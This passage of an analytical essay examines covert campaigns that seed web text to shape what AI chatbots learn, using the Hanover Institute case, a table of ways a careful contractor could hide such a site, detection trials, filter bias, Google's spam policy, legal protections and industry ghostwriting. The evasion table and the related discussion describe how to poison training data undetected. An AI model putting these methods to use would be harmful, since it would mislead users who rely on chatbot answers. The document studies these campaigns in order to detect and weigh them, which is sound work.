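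A careful seeder has no reason to publish a flood of articles anyway. Few people outside the Arle valley would write about the dam, so a few dozen good articles could make up most of what a model learns about it. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that reputable news organisations fill such gaps in coverage in advance. A newspaper that took this advice and a contractor who exploited the gap would both publish well-sourced articles on a neglected subject, and a filter that examined only the articles could not tell the two apart.

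### What would have hidden the Hanover Institute

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy, the imitation think tank that the advertising firm Piro set up for the Israeli government, wrote its text more carefully than Storm-1516 did. Its study *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) analyses the transcripts of popular YouTube videos. It reports that 19 of the 36 state a contested claim as fact, and that 30 of the 50 such statements favour the Palestinian narrative and 19 the Israeli one. It includes a section on methods and limitations, with a warning that some of its counts do not measure bias. A filter that rewards clear explanation would probably score it well. Other Hanover reports are worse, and 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* compares some of their answers to word salad.

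Reporters exposed the site within weeks. *Pro-Israel website publishes hundreds of reports to shape responses of AI chatbots* (Cakirtekin, 2026) says that a Guardian analysis published on 26 August counted 124 reports and more than 560,000 words in nine days, with 73 of the reports published on just two of those days. Nearly every headline was a question that someone might ask a chatbot. Arab News' *Israel-funded campaign used fake US think tank to influence AI chatbots* adds that the Guardian found no evidence that the institute was a legal entity anywhere. The Guardian also found that 20 reports gave the same reply to accusations of genocide or apartheid, that no court had entered a verdict.

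The site also had a file to help language models read it. The file first came from a company that helps websites get cited by AI systems, but according to NDTV Profit's *Israel-Funded Fake Think Tank Website Floods Web To Influence AI Chatbot Results*, a customised version later replaced it.

A more careful contractor could have hidden most of this. The prices below are estimates.

| What gave the site away | How to hide it | Price |
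|---|---|---|
| 124 reports in nine days | Publish two a week | More than a year's delay |
| File linked to an AI-visibility company | Replace or delete it | Almost nothing |
| Question headlines and a repeated legal caveat | Have an editor vary them | A few weeks' work |
| Prose that detection tools attribute to AI | Have people write it | Over two years' work for one writer at 1,000 words a day |
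| No staff, authors or legal entity | Register a body and employ named researchers | Salaries, and the researchers' reputations |
| Sponsor named in the footer and in public filings | Leave the name out | A breach of US law |

Lack of money alone would not have stopped Piro from doing better work. The Jerusalem Post found $1 million in disclosed work orders, or about $8,000 for each of the first 124 reports, although 404 Media's account of the invoices shows that the money also covered audience research, scripts and distribution planning. The institute defends its lack of bylines on its website, saying that findings should be judged by their sources, that the subject attracts harassment, and that the footer and the Justice Department's register show who is responsible. Some reputable publishers also omit bylines, so the lack of them proves little by itself.

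The sponsor's name is the only item in the table that a contractor can't lawfully remove. Piro (2026) named the Israeli government's advertising agency as the body behind its client in its registration of 2 June, two months before the site began publishing, so the public record identified the sponsor before anyone analysed the prose. The Arle dam company has no such legal duty, and it could pay to remove everything else in the table.

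### Ownership, payment and timing

When a campaign's text is original, edited by humans and published gradually, the remaining evidence is who owns the sites, who pays for them and when they published. Developers can get some of this evidence.

Payment is the hardest of these facts to learn. If a foreign sponsor obeys the law, a developer can check the U.S. Department of Justice's register, which lists each of Piro's filings with its date, its client and a link to the document. For other sponsors, the developer would have to rely on leaks, journalists or an admission, and it has no power to demand invoices.

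Ownership is easier to learn, at least in part. Some sites name their owner, company registers name others, and sites built by one contractor may share a server or a template. A seeder can hide these links by setting up each site separately, though this costs more. Knowing the owner lets a developer judge many pages together. In the Storm-1516 articles, leaks exposed 9% of the pages but 60% of the sites, and a developer who could also connect the sites would have needed only one leak to question all 84 sites.

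Developers already have data on timing, since a crawler records when it fetched each page. Those records are more reliable than the dates publishers print. For example, the Hanover study of explainer videos is dated 26 June, with an update on 6 August, the day the site began publishing. A developer who trusted the June date would think the institute was several weeks older than it was.

But timing reveals only coordination, and open campaigns can be coordinated too. A public hearing on the dam would prompt the residents, the hydrologist and the contractor to publish in the same week. The forty residents also agreed to write together, so their articles might cluster more tightly than those of a contractor who spread the work over two years. A developer who used bursts of publishing to find hidden campaigns, without knowing who owns or paid for the sites, could easily flag the residents' open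 one.

### A trial in which only the testers know the answers

Nobody can count the careful seeding campaigns that have escaped notice, so studies of exposed campaigns can't show how often detection fails. To measure that, testers would need campaigns whose sponsors they know but keep hidden from the detectors.

Testers could ask public relations agencies to disclose, in confidence, past campaigns they ran for hidden clients. Planting new ones on the live web would mislead real readers and leave the text in archives for years. For each disclosed campaign, the testers would find an open campaign on a similar subject whose backers can document their funding. A coin toss would decide which of the two goes into the trial. Detection teams would then receive the pages as a crawler saved them, without sponsors' names, and say which campaigns had hidden sponsors.

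With 40 subjects, a team that guessed would get 26 or more right about 4% of the time, so a score of 26 would be reasonable evidence of skill. The testers could run the trial first with text alone, then add capture dates and links, and then add whatever a developer could find out about ownership, using new campaigns each time. Success on text alone would show that today's seeders haven't reached convergence. If the teams succeeded only after they learned who owned the sites, developers who want to exclude hidden campaigns would do better to spend money on investigators than on classifiers.

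A test on forty subjects would not show that a method is safe to use on everyone. To be 95% confident that a filter wrongly flags fewer than 1% of honest campaigns, testers would have to run it on about 300 of them without wrongly flagging any. They would also have to check the funding of all 300, because some supposedly honest campaigns could be run by seeders whom nobody has caught.

The design's weak point is that the agencies with the most to hide would be the least likely to volunteer, so a good score on the volunteers' campaigns would probably overstate how well the method works on other agencies' campaigns.

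## What filtering advocacy costs lawful speakers

Any filter strict enough to stop careful seeders will also drop some honest pages. Suppose one of them is the hydrologist's essay on the Arle dam. She loses a little influence over what chatbots tell people about the dam, and she will probably never find out. People who ask a chatbot about the dam may also miss an argument they would have wanted to hear. This isn't censorship in the usual sense, since the essay stays online where the newspaper's readers can find it, and nobody punishes her for writing it.

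Losing one essay matters very little, since filters already drop most of the web. The loss becomes serious if filters keep dropping writing by the same kinds of people or from the same side of an argument. Nobody seems to have measured this for advocacy, but researchers have measured it for other writing.

### Whose pages filters drop

The best-known case is C4, a corpus that Google researchers built from Common Crawl in 2019. They dropped every page containing any word from a list of obscene and sexual terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found that this blocklist had removed about 42% of the pages in African American English, but only about 6% of those in White-aligned English. The blocklist had also removed a disproportionate share of pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. The dialect figures are rough because they come from a statistical tool trained on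 tweets.

If 10% of the crawled pages were in African American English and the rest in White-aligned English, filtering at these rates would reduce the African American English share to 6.4%.

Most developers now rely more on trained classifiers than on word lists, and classifiers have their own biases. *AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024) used 10.3 million self-descriptions from people's websites to infer what the owners did and where they came from, then ran ten quality and language filters on the sites. Some quality classifiers in effect filtered by subject, and language filters missed English pages from some parts of the world. A classifier that filters by subject might treat the Arle residents differently depending on whether they wrote as anglers or as engineers, even if they wrote equally well.

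Newer studies suggest that the problem has continued. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on African American Language, another name for the dialect in the C4 audit. Most of them were more likely to keep texts in White Mainstream English. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretraining filters on Common Crawl sentences that mentioned people's gender or region of origin. It also tested three guardrails, programs that block unwanted output once a chatbot is in use. These systems disproportionately flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans. Text about the same group can therefore be removed both before training and when the model answers.

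*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) weakens the argument that quality filters must cause such losses in order to remove abuse. The filters left most of the toxic text in place but removed many mentions of people, in this case with the heaviest losses among mentions of men. Removing toxicity therefore cannot explain those losses. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the filter, so a developer has to test each one.

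These studies measure dialect and mentions of identity, not advocacy, and a sentence about transgender people need not come from a transgender writer. They are still relevant to advocacy because people who campaign for a group almost always name it. Their opponents do too, so a filter that reacts to the name will remove pages from both sides. This may leave little text on the subject rather than a slanted selection, which is still harmful because seeders have the most influence on neglected subjects.

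### Google and the newspapers

Web search provides a fuller record of what happens when a rule against manipulation catches lawful publishers. In March 2024 Google announced a policy against "site reputation abuse", in which an outside company places pages on a respected site so that they rank higher than they would elsewhere. A payday lender might pay a newspaper to host its advertising copy. The search trade calls this "parasite SEO" (search-engine optimisation). Like Google's other spam rules, the policy depended on the publisher's purpose. Human reviewers began enforcing it that May through manual actions, penalties that lower the offending part of a site in the results or remove it. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Google was still enforcing the policy only through manual actions in November.

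Newspapers were an obvious target because many earn money from coupon pages, sponsored articles and product reviews with affiliate links, which pay the publisher a commission on sales. Some had outside companies produce these sections. At first, a publisher could hope to defend such a section by showing that it supervised the work. In November 2024, Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* removed that defence. Google had reviewed licensing deals, partial ownership and white-label services, in which one company makes content that another publishes as its own. It concluded that the content was still third-party, however much the host was involved.

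Google's site reputation abuse policy had quick effects. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) described a German search for discount codes where many news sites had ranked near the top, but none of the top results now came from an outside company's section on another site. In December 2024 the same outlet had reported that Forbes dropped freelancers over the policy, although Google's guidance said that freelance work alone broke no rule. A publisher that can't be sure how a reviewer will judge its purpose may give up lawful work to be safe.

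Publishers complained to the European Commission about Google's spam policy. *Google's spam policy hit by EU antitrust complaint from German media company* (Reuters, 2025) covered a complaint from ActMeraki, a Hamburg firm, which echoed an earlier joint complaint by the European Publishers Council and others. On 13 November 2025 the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a European Union law that places special duties on the largest online platforms. The DMA requires Google to give publishers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search engine, and a breach can lead to a fine of up to 10% of the worldwide annual turnover of Google's parent company.

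According to SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025), the Commission argued that Google's policy seemed to hit a common and legitimate way for publishers to earn money. The Current reported signs that commercial pages had fallen so far down the search results that users effectively couldn't see them. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said she wanted to make sure news publishers weren't losing important revenue at a difficult time for the industry.

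Google's *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam* replied that the investigation was misguided. It said that a scammer on a respected site fools both readers and ranking systems, that small sites competing on their own content supported the policy, and that a German court had dismissed a similar claim. Google's examples were payday lenders and weight-loss pills, while the Commission's were newspapers with commercial partners. Both descriptions can fit the same arrangement, in which a company pays to use a trusted site's reputation. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much that reputation should benefit the company.

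In May 2026 Google offered changes to its spam policy to avoid an EU antitrust fine, and interested parties had about a week to comment, according to The Star's *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026). The Next Web's *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026) noted that the full terms were not public.

The outcome became clear on 28 August, when Google published its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). From 30 August, manual actions under the policy stopped affecting searches made in the European Economic Area (the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). There Google may instead separate the section from its host, so that over time it ranks independently. Reviewers can still demote it in searches made elsewhere, so the same page can rank much lower in Boston than in Berlin. Site owners can ask Google to reconsider,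 and some can then take the dispute to mediation.

The Commission welcomed this but doesn't appear to have closed the case. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it would monitor how Google applied the revised policy, according to Mint's *Google changes Europe spam policy as EU fine could reach 10%*. When it opened the investigation, the Commission aimed to finish within twelve months, by mid-November 2026. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* reports that the change covers only penalties imposed by human reviewers, while automatic systems do most of the ranking.

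The change has critics on the other side too. *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes much European regulation of American technology companies, argues that the change will let more low-quality pages benefit from other sites' rankings. The article mentions a spring 2025 survey in which 33% of European consumers said that online search had become worse under the DMA, but that survey took place more than a year before this change. Neither side has published figures on how many pages the policy demoted, how much publishers lost, or whether European results have since become worse.

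### Why ranking a page separately doesn't silence it

Google normally presumes that a page is about as good as the rest of its site. This helps a new article in a trusted newspaper rank well before anyone has linked to it, but parasite pages exploit it too. Separating a section from the rest of the site removes this presumption for that section. Google says its systems gradually learn to rank the section on its own merits, so it doesn't lose the host's ranking signals at once. The section's casino pages, for example, then compete with other casino pages without the host's advantage. Google also says that neither the separation nor an earlier manual action counts against the section.

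Imagine that the dam company pays the regional newspaper to host a supplement called "Living with the Lake". In an invented scoring system, the supplement gets 30 points on its own merits and 40 from the newspaper's reputation, which puts it ahead of the residents' site, which has 45. A severe manual action might push the supplement so far down that hardly anyone looking for the company's side of the argument would find it. Scoring it separately from the newspaper would remove only those 40 points, leaving it below the residents' site but still in the results.

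Separation is gentler than it may feel to a publisher. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, describes it as the withdrawal of a subsidy, but adds that the result may be much the same for a coupon page or a casino review. A section that ranked well only because of its host will fall under either separation or a manual action. Sections good enough to rank without help benefit from separation, because a manual action would have pushed them down too.

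Google also had to explain more precisely when a section belongs to its host. Its reviewers look at whether the design and quality match the rest of the site, who takes responsibility for the content, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. A coupon section that a newspaper selects, labels as commercial and takes responsibility for will probably pass. An unsigned article selling CBD oil, copied from a marketplace and unreachable from the site's menus, will probably fail. The policy doesn't cover columns, opinion pieces, press-release services, or advertorials meant for the publication's own readers. It therefore leaves most open advocacy alone, and the dispute is more relevant to commercial publishing than to political speech.

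A developer could apply the same idea to a corpus. Ostendorff's findings give it some reason to score whole sites. If each page then inherited its site's score, "Living with the Lake" would enter the corpus with the newspaper's score. Scoring the supplement by its own pages would remove that advantage without excluding the text.

Applying separation to training data raises two difficulties. First, a search user can scroll down to the twelfth result, but a model learns nothing from a page that falls just below a cut-off. Separation would therefore avoid silencing anyone only if developers gave lower-scoring text less weight instead of dropping it. Second, Google tells site owners when a reviewer has acted against their site and lets them object. No developer appears to do this for its training data, and it would be hard to do for billions of pages.

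### What American law protects

Developers who want to exclude hidden campaigns would have to decide whether to exclude anonymous ones too. American law strongly protects anonymous advocacy, at least against the government. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Westerville, Ohio, against a proposed school tax. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state fined her $100 for distributing unsigned campaign literature. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the Ohio law 7–2, holding that freedom of speech includes an author's choice to remain anonymous. Some authors make that choice because they fear retaliation, and others because they want readers to judge an argument without knowing who is making it.

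The protection has limits. The Ohio law covered even completely true leaflets, and the Court left room for narrower rules against fraud. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld rules that made the sponsors of certain election broadcasts identify themselves. An individual with a leaflet therefore has a much stronger claim to anonymity than the sponsor of an expensive election advertisement. Covert coordination, in which one sponsor poses as many independent speakers, differs even more from McIntyre's leafleting, because she misled nobody about how many people were paying for the leaflets.

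McIntyre's victory wouldn't help her get her writing into a training corpus, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. A developer could lawfully drop every page that doesn't name its sponsor. That rule would exclude the contractor's pages if he left out his client's name, but it would also exclude pages by a tenant who writes anonymously about her landlord or an employee who reveals dangerous work on the dam. The contractor could easily evade the rule by inventing a sponsor, which the tenant may be too honest to do.

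The law on foreign influence generally requires labels rather than imposing bans. FARA, which requires the footers on Clock Tower X's sites, lets foreign agents publish as long as they identify themselves. The Supreme Court upheld an older version of this scheme in *Meese v. Keene* (1987). Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain that the Justice Department had classified as "political propaganda". The majority reasoned that the law did not keep any film from the public and only gave viewers more information.

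By contrast, in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The two cases concern what the government may do, but they also suggest that a developer who excludes a foreign government's text, instead of adding a label that tells the model or reader who paid for it, decides for people, without their knowledge, whether to weigh its argument.

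The law also protects private curators. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform is expressing itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts in a feed, much as a newspaper does when it chooses its articles. A government therefore cannot force the platform to carry more of some viewpoint merely because it wants a better balance.

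This would probably help a developer who faced a law requiring it to train on particular views, but *Moody* doesn't settle the question. The Court did not finally decide whether either state's law was valid, and the majority mainly discussed feeds like Facebook's, which users see. The majority left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the answer might differ if a company handed its moderation decisions to an AI tool. People outside the company don't normally read a pretraining corpus, and software makes nearly all the choices about what goes into it. A court might therefore see filtering as an engineering step, or as something closer to editing because it helps a developer shape what its model will say.

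In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing views the officials dislike. A developer is free to exclude sites it finds in the foreign-agent register, but a regulator who threatened the developer into doing so would probably be breaking the law.

### Whether anyone is owed a place in a corpus

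No court or statute appears to recognise a right to be included in training data. Writers who sue over AI training have usually wanted to be left out or paid. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. European copyright law lets rights holders who have published work online refuse commercial text and data mining, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect those refusals. The Act also requires them to publish a summary of their training content. A summary might show the residents that their local newspaper was a source, but it gives them no way to object if the newspaper was left out.

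The DMA comes closest to imposing a duty of fair treatment. Its rule on fair access covers search engines, app stores and social networks, but not training corpora. The publishers won changes because Google Search was already subject to that duty, and because publishers can see when their pages fall in the rankings.

The best argument for a right to inclusion comes from *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), in which the US Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a 1992 law requiring cable companies to carry local broadcast stations. One reason was that a cable company controlled most of the channels reaching its subscribers' homes, so a station it dropped might lose much of its audience. If most people came to rely on three or four chatbots for information, the developers might have similar control over what reached them. But a chatbot's user can still open a browser, and the chatbot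 can often look up pages that its developer left out of the training data. The comparison also works only for rules that don't favour a viewpoint, and deciding which campaigns a developer must include would almost inevitably involve judging their content.

Defenders of filtering object to any such right on the grounds that nobody is owed a place in a corpus. Newspapers reject most of the letters they receive, and libraries don't buy most books. A developer has to choose somehow, and a rejected writer can still publish. A legal right to inclusion would also help the Arle contractor, which has lawyers and 300 sites, before it helped the residents. Clock Tower X, which publishes openly and lawfully, would have as good a claim as the Pro-Animal Wikipedians. It would be very difficult to draft a right that protected the residents without also protecting the contractor.

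The reply is that a handful of developers now decide for a great many readers. A writer whose letter one newspaper rejects can send it to another, but this works only because editors make different choices. Suppose that five developers each drop 25% of honest advocates' pages, the share discarded by the illustrative filter described earlier. About 0.1% of honest pages (0.25⁵) would be missing from all five corpora if the developers' mistakes were independent, but 25% would be missing if all five used the same filter. Since many developers start from Common Crawl and can use the same public classifiers, their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. It is not publicly known how similar the leading laboratories' filters are.

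The first reply is convincing about what a developer owes an individual writer, and the second is a good reason to care how developers filter. Readers have the most at stake, and they can't tell which arguments are missing. Their interest doesn't require developers to accept any particular page, but it is a reason to test filters on honest campaigns from different groups and sides, and to publish the error rates. Developers could also tell a site's owner, on request, whether a filter excludes the site, as Google tells publishers about manual actions. The residents could then fix a fault or complain publicly, although the contractor could use the same service to learn which of his sites had been caught.

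## Whether honest persuasion is still expensive

Even if a developer tested its filters on every kind of honest campaign, the Arle residents would still need to know what it costs to compete with the dam company's contractor. Cost parity ties his price to theirs, but that protects people who ask chatbots about the dam only if honest persuasion costs enough to discourage flooding the training data, and if true claims are cheaper to spread than false ones. AI has made writing cheaper for everyone. Long before that, it was doubtful that true claims were cheaper to spread, because companies have often bought respectable support for claims that suited them.

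### What earned signals cost now

Fluent text now costs much less to produce. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) sampled more than 5 million crawlable pages from 2019 to 2026. After correcting for the errors of several detection tools, it estimates that almost a quarter of pages contained some AI-written text by August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. Ahrefs, which has a commercial interest because it sells software to search marketers, reported in 2025 that 74% of new pages included AI content. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites made up mainly of machine-generated text, cites that figure and lists six commercial services that build websites with AI. Some of them promise a site within minutes, so the contractor's imitation newspapers are getting cheaper to make too.

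These shares aren't prices, but they fit a steep fall in the cost of drafting. Cheaper drafting can make honesty relatively more expensive, because an honest article also has to be checked. Suppose that $250 of the hydrologist's $400 essay pays for writing and $150 for checking the flood records. A careless author who skips the checking pays $250, so the careful essay costs 1.6 times as much. If AI cuts the cost of drafting to $10, the careful essay costs $160 and the careless one $10, a ratio of 16. AI can help with checking too, but only an author who cares whether the essay is right will pay for that.

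Links seem to have kept more of their value. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that AI text was most common, and growing fastest, on the pages least central in the web's network of links, and rarest on the most central pages. That is encouraging because Common Crawl uses centrality to decide what to fetch. But many central sites belong to old institutions that had writers and links before AI arrived, so the pattern doesn't show that a determined seeder would find links hard to get.

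Marketers have found a cheap substitute for honest persuasion. In a January 2026 Wall Street Journal column that Mint republished, Christopher Mims described how the agency First Page Sage gets its clients into chatbots' answers. It places a claim, such as that a hot tub is "highest-rated for sciatica", on at least ten websites, usually ones owned by its other clients. The column concerns live search, but crawlers can collect the same pages for training. The agency's founder, Evan Bailyn, also described failing to help a client that wanted ChatGPT to say it wasn't based in China. Major media had already covered the company's origins, and Bailyn said, "We can't fight against that." One salesman's anecdote is thin evidence, but it suggests that independent coverage can make some false claims very expensive to promote.

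Public relations firms have a reason to stress the value of such coverage. Hill (2026), the marketing vice president of the agency PAN, reports its analysis of more than 11,000 links that ChatGPT cited in reply to questions from technology and healthcare executives. PAN classed 44% as "PR-influenced", a broad category that includes reviews, social platforms and industry forums, and 17% as editorial coverage. Hill also writes that 31% of the links ChatGPT cited for senior buyers were misattributed or invented, which makes the breakdown hard to interpret. Neither Hill nor Mims gives the price of a placement, though Mims writes that small and midsize businesses are paying "big bucks".

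Clock Tower X's first contract gives a rough upper limit on the price of readership. It paid $1.5 million a month and set a target of 50 million paid views a month. If the firm met the target, each view cost at most three cents, and probably less, because the same money also paid for websites and videos. Few of those viewers would have followed an argument to its end, but a filter that counted visits would count them the same as those who did.

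There is no set price for getting a claim into Wikipedia. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians spent only their time, but they could cite existing sources. An advocate whose claim has no reliable source must first get someone to publish one, as companies have long done.

### Science that the tobacco industry paid for

In 1954 American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with the help of John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. Funding science let them present the link between smoking and cancer as an open question. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, internal documents later showed that the industry knew smoking was dangerous and addictive while it spent large sums on research claiming that tobacco does not cause cancer. A 1998 legal settlement dissolved the committee's successor and two similar bodies, and in 2006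 a federal court barred American companies from rebuilding them.

The claim was false, but scientists, institutions and publications backed it. The first research based on internal tobacco documents appeared in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, about four decades after the committee began. Until then, a data filter like those developers use today would have had no better access to the companies' intentions than readers did.

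Sponsored research can be accurate and still be useful to its sponsor. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) found that publications with tobacco involvement or funding were mainly about chemistry, toxicology, pharmacology and agriculture, and much less often about health. A sound paper on leaf chemistry deserves to pass peer review. Reviewers judge the study they are given and can't ask why the company funded it instead of another.

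Philip Morris also gradually acquired scientific standing. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives* describes a 1994 report, commissioned by the company's lawyers, in which six toxicologists concluded that cigarette ingredients were "not hazardous under the conditions of use". By 1997 the company had joined two toxicology societies so that its scientists could present and publish results. Readers normally take expert authorship and publication as signs of quality, and the company could pay for the work behind both.

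Studies with industry ties tend to reach conclusions that favour the industry. According to *Big tobacco's dirty tricks*, a 2019 analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes found that 95.1% of the studies without financial conflicts reported potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those funded by the tobacco industry. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* reports that studies with ties to the meat industry were 16 times more likely to favour meat products, although only a small proportion of the reviewed studies had such ties. These associations don't prove that money changed any result, since companies may choose researchers who already agree with them. But a model that learns from how often a conclusion appears would be affected either way.

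### The ghostwritten review of glyphosate

In 2000 the journal Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology published a review of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. The named authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans under expected conditions of use. In an email that emerged from a lawsuit in 2017, a Monsanto employee discussed producing another paper with outside scientists. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes the employee's suggestion of "keeping the cost down" by having Monsanto write the paper and the scientists edit and sign it. The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review that way.

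The email is unusually direct evidence about price, although it gives no sum. Paying outside experts to write was the expensive part, so an honest article would have cost Monsanto more than one it wrote itself under their names.

In a 2025 paper, Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, traced what happened to the review. They summarise the paper in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025). The review ranks among the 0.1% most cited academic works on glyphosate, and the great majority of papers that cite it don't mention its questionable origins. Public health agencies, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, cited it without caveats even after 2017. Wikipedia's articles on Roundup and similar weedkillers also mentioned it. Several editors tried to add a note about the ghostwriting,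 but more senior editors kept it out. Editors defended the source, arguing that a peer-reviewed journal had published it and never retracted it.

Other ghostwritten work has also done well. *Hosts and Guests in the Haunted House* describes Philippe Gorry's analysis of 92 medical articles identified in legal documents as "ghost-managed", meaning that drug companies organised their production behind the scenes. The articles were cited about ten times as often as typical articles in the same journals, and the named authors' prestige explained almost none of the difference. Lawsuits tend to concern major drugs, which people write about anyway, so the figure probably overstates the effect of ghost management itself.

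Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the glyphosate review on 25 July 2025, and it did so in late November. Its co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, said that Monsanto employees had apparently co-written the review without acknowledgment. He also objected that its conclusions on cancer relied on unpublished Monsanto studies although other studies existed. He told Retraction Watch that no one had complained to him before, and that the journal could have retracted the review as early as 2017.

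The retraction doesn't show that the review's conclusion was false. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026), Borgert, Abdollahi and 64 colleagues objected that the notice named no substantive scientific flaw. They say that the missing studies belonged to other companies, that the review disclosed this, and that later panels with access to those studies reached similar conclusions. However, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency considers it unlikely to be a human carcinogen.

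The two sides also dispute how much the review mattered. The retraction notice, as Nestle (2025) quotes it, says the review significantly influenced regulatory decisions for decades. Borgert and colleagues reply that modern regulators don't rely on secondary reviews, and that the European Food Safety Authority said ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says Monsanto's involvement "did not rise to the level of authorship", according to Undark (2026).

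It is hard to treat anyone in this dispute as neutral. Ten of the 66 researchers disclosed relevant employment, consulting or legal work. The group points out that the Rockefeller Family Fund paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's study, and links the fund to litigation campaigns against industry. Helmut Greim, one of the 66, was the lead author of a later review that the group cites in support. The review's publisher, Taylor & Francis, is investigating it and another paper after claims that Monsanto ghostwrote them. The publisher says it recently received new information about both but has given no details. The Monsanto email that mentioned the 2000 review also proposed using the names of Greim and one of the other paper's two authors. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026), a co-author of Greim's review stands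 by its integrity, an author of the other paper denies ghostwriting, and Greim's review openly listed a Monsanto employee as a co-author. If the suspicions proved right, some of the apparently independent confirmations would have come from one company, as with the contractor's 300 sites.

The 2000 review is a problem for cost parity because it would have passed. It had peer review, expert names, hundreds of citations and official use, and no seeder could reasonably be required to have more. A developer who demanded all of this would have excluded most of the Arle residents and kept Monsanto's paper.

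### Reliable publishers block crawlers more often

Honest publishers may also be keeping their text out of AI training data. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask named crawlers to stay away. Crawlers can ignore it, though the major AI companies say that theirs comply, and earlier research suggests that they generally do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses outlets' accuracy. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones completely banned at least one AI crawler.

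The gap had grown quickly. In September 2023, shortly after OpenAI announced its crawler, the reputable share was 23% and the misinformation share was 4.6%. Popularity doesn't fully explain the difference, because the two groups behaved similarly only among roughly the 10,000 most visited sites.

Common Crawl's crawler matters most for many pretraining corpora. By May 2025, about 48% of the reputable sites banned it, compared with about 3% of the misinformation sites. If the crawler obeyed these bans, it could still reach about 52% of the reputable sites and 97% of the misinformation sites. A corpus that would otherwise have drawn on equal numbers of each would then draw on almost twice as many misinformation sites as reputable ones.

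This makes honest influence more expensive. Suppose the hydrologist places her $400 essay in a reputable newspaper without knowing its policy on crawlers. There is about a 52% chance that Common Crawl can fetch it, so she pays $770 on average for each essay it can fetch. A filter designed to make the contractor pay $400 would still leave him with an advantage. Newspapers could reduce her cost by letting crawlers fetch their opinion pages and blocking the rest, which robots.txt allows. Few seem interested, since reputable sites that named an AI crawler banned it from the whole site 98.4% of the time.

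These figures overstate the imbalance. Some sites refuse a crawler's requests regardless of their robots.txt rules. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused them. The team couldn't see what any commercial developer trains on. Other sites may quote or republish a blocked newspaper's articles, and some developers pay for access, as OpenAI does under agreements with News Corp and the Associated Press. Where publishers block crawlers in order to sell licences, developers can restore the balance by buying them.

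*AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind 2026) is a report by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington policy institute that calls itself nonpartisan but supports Israel and generally favours a hard line against Iran, Russia and China. FDD researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan in October and November 2025, requesting sources each time. State-aligned media appeared in 57% of the answers. Siskind blames open access for propaganda in chatbots' answers, because leading Western newspapers use paywalls or block crawlers, while outlets such as Al Jazeera and China Daily are free to read.

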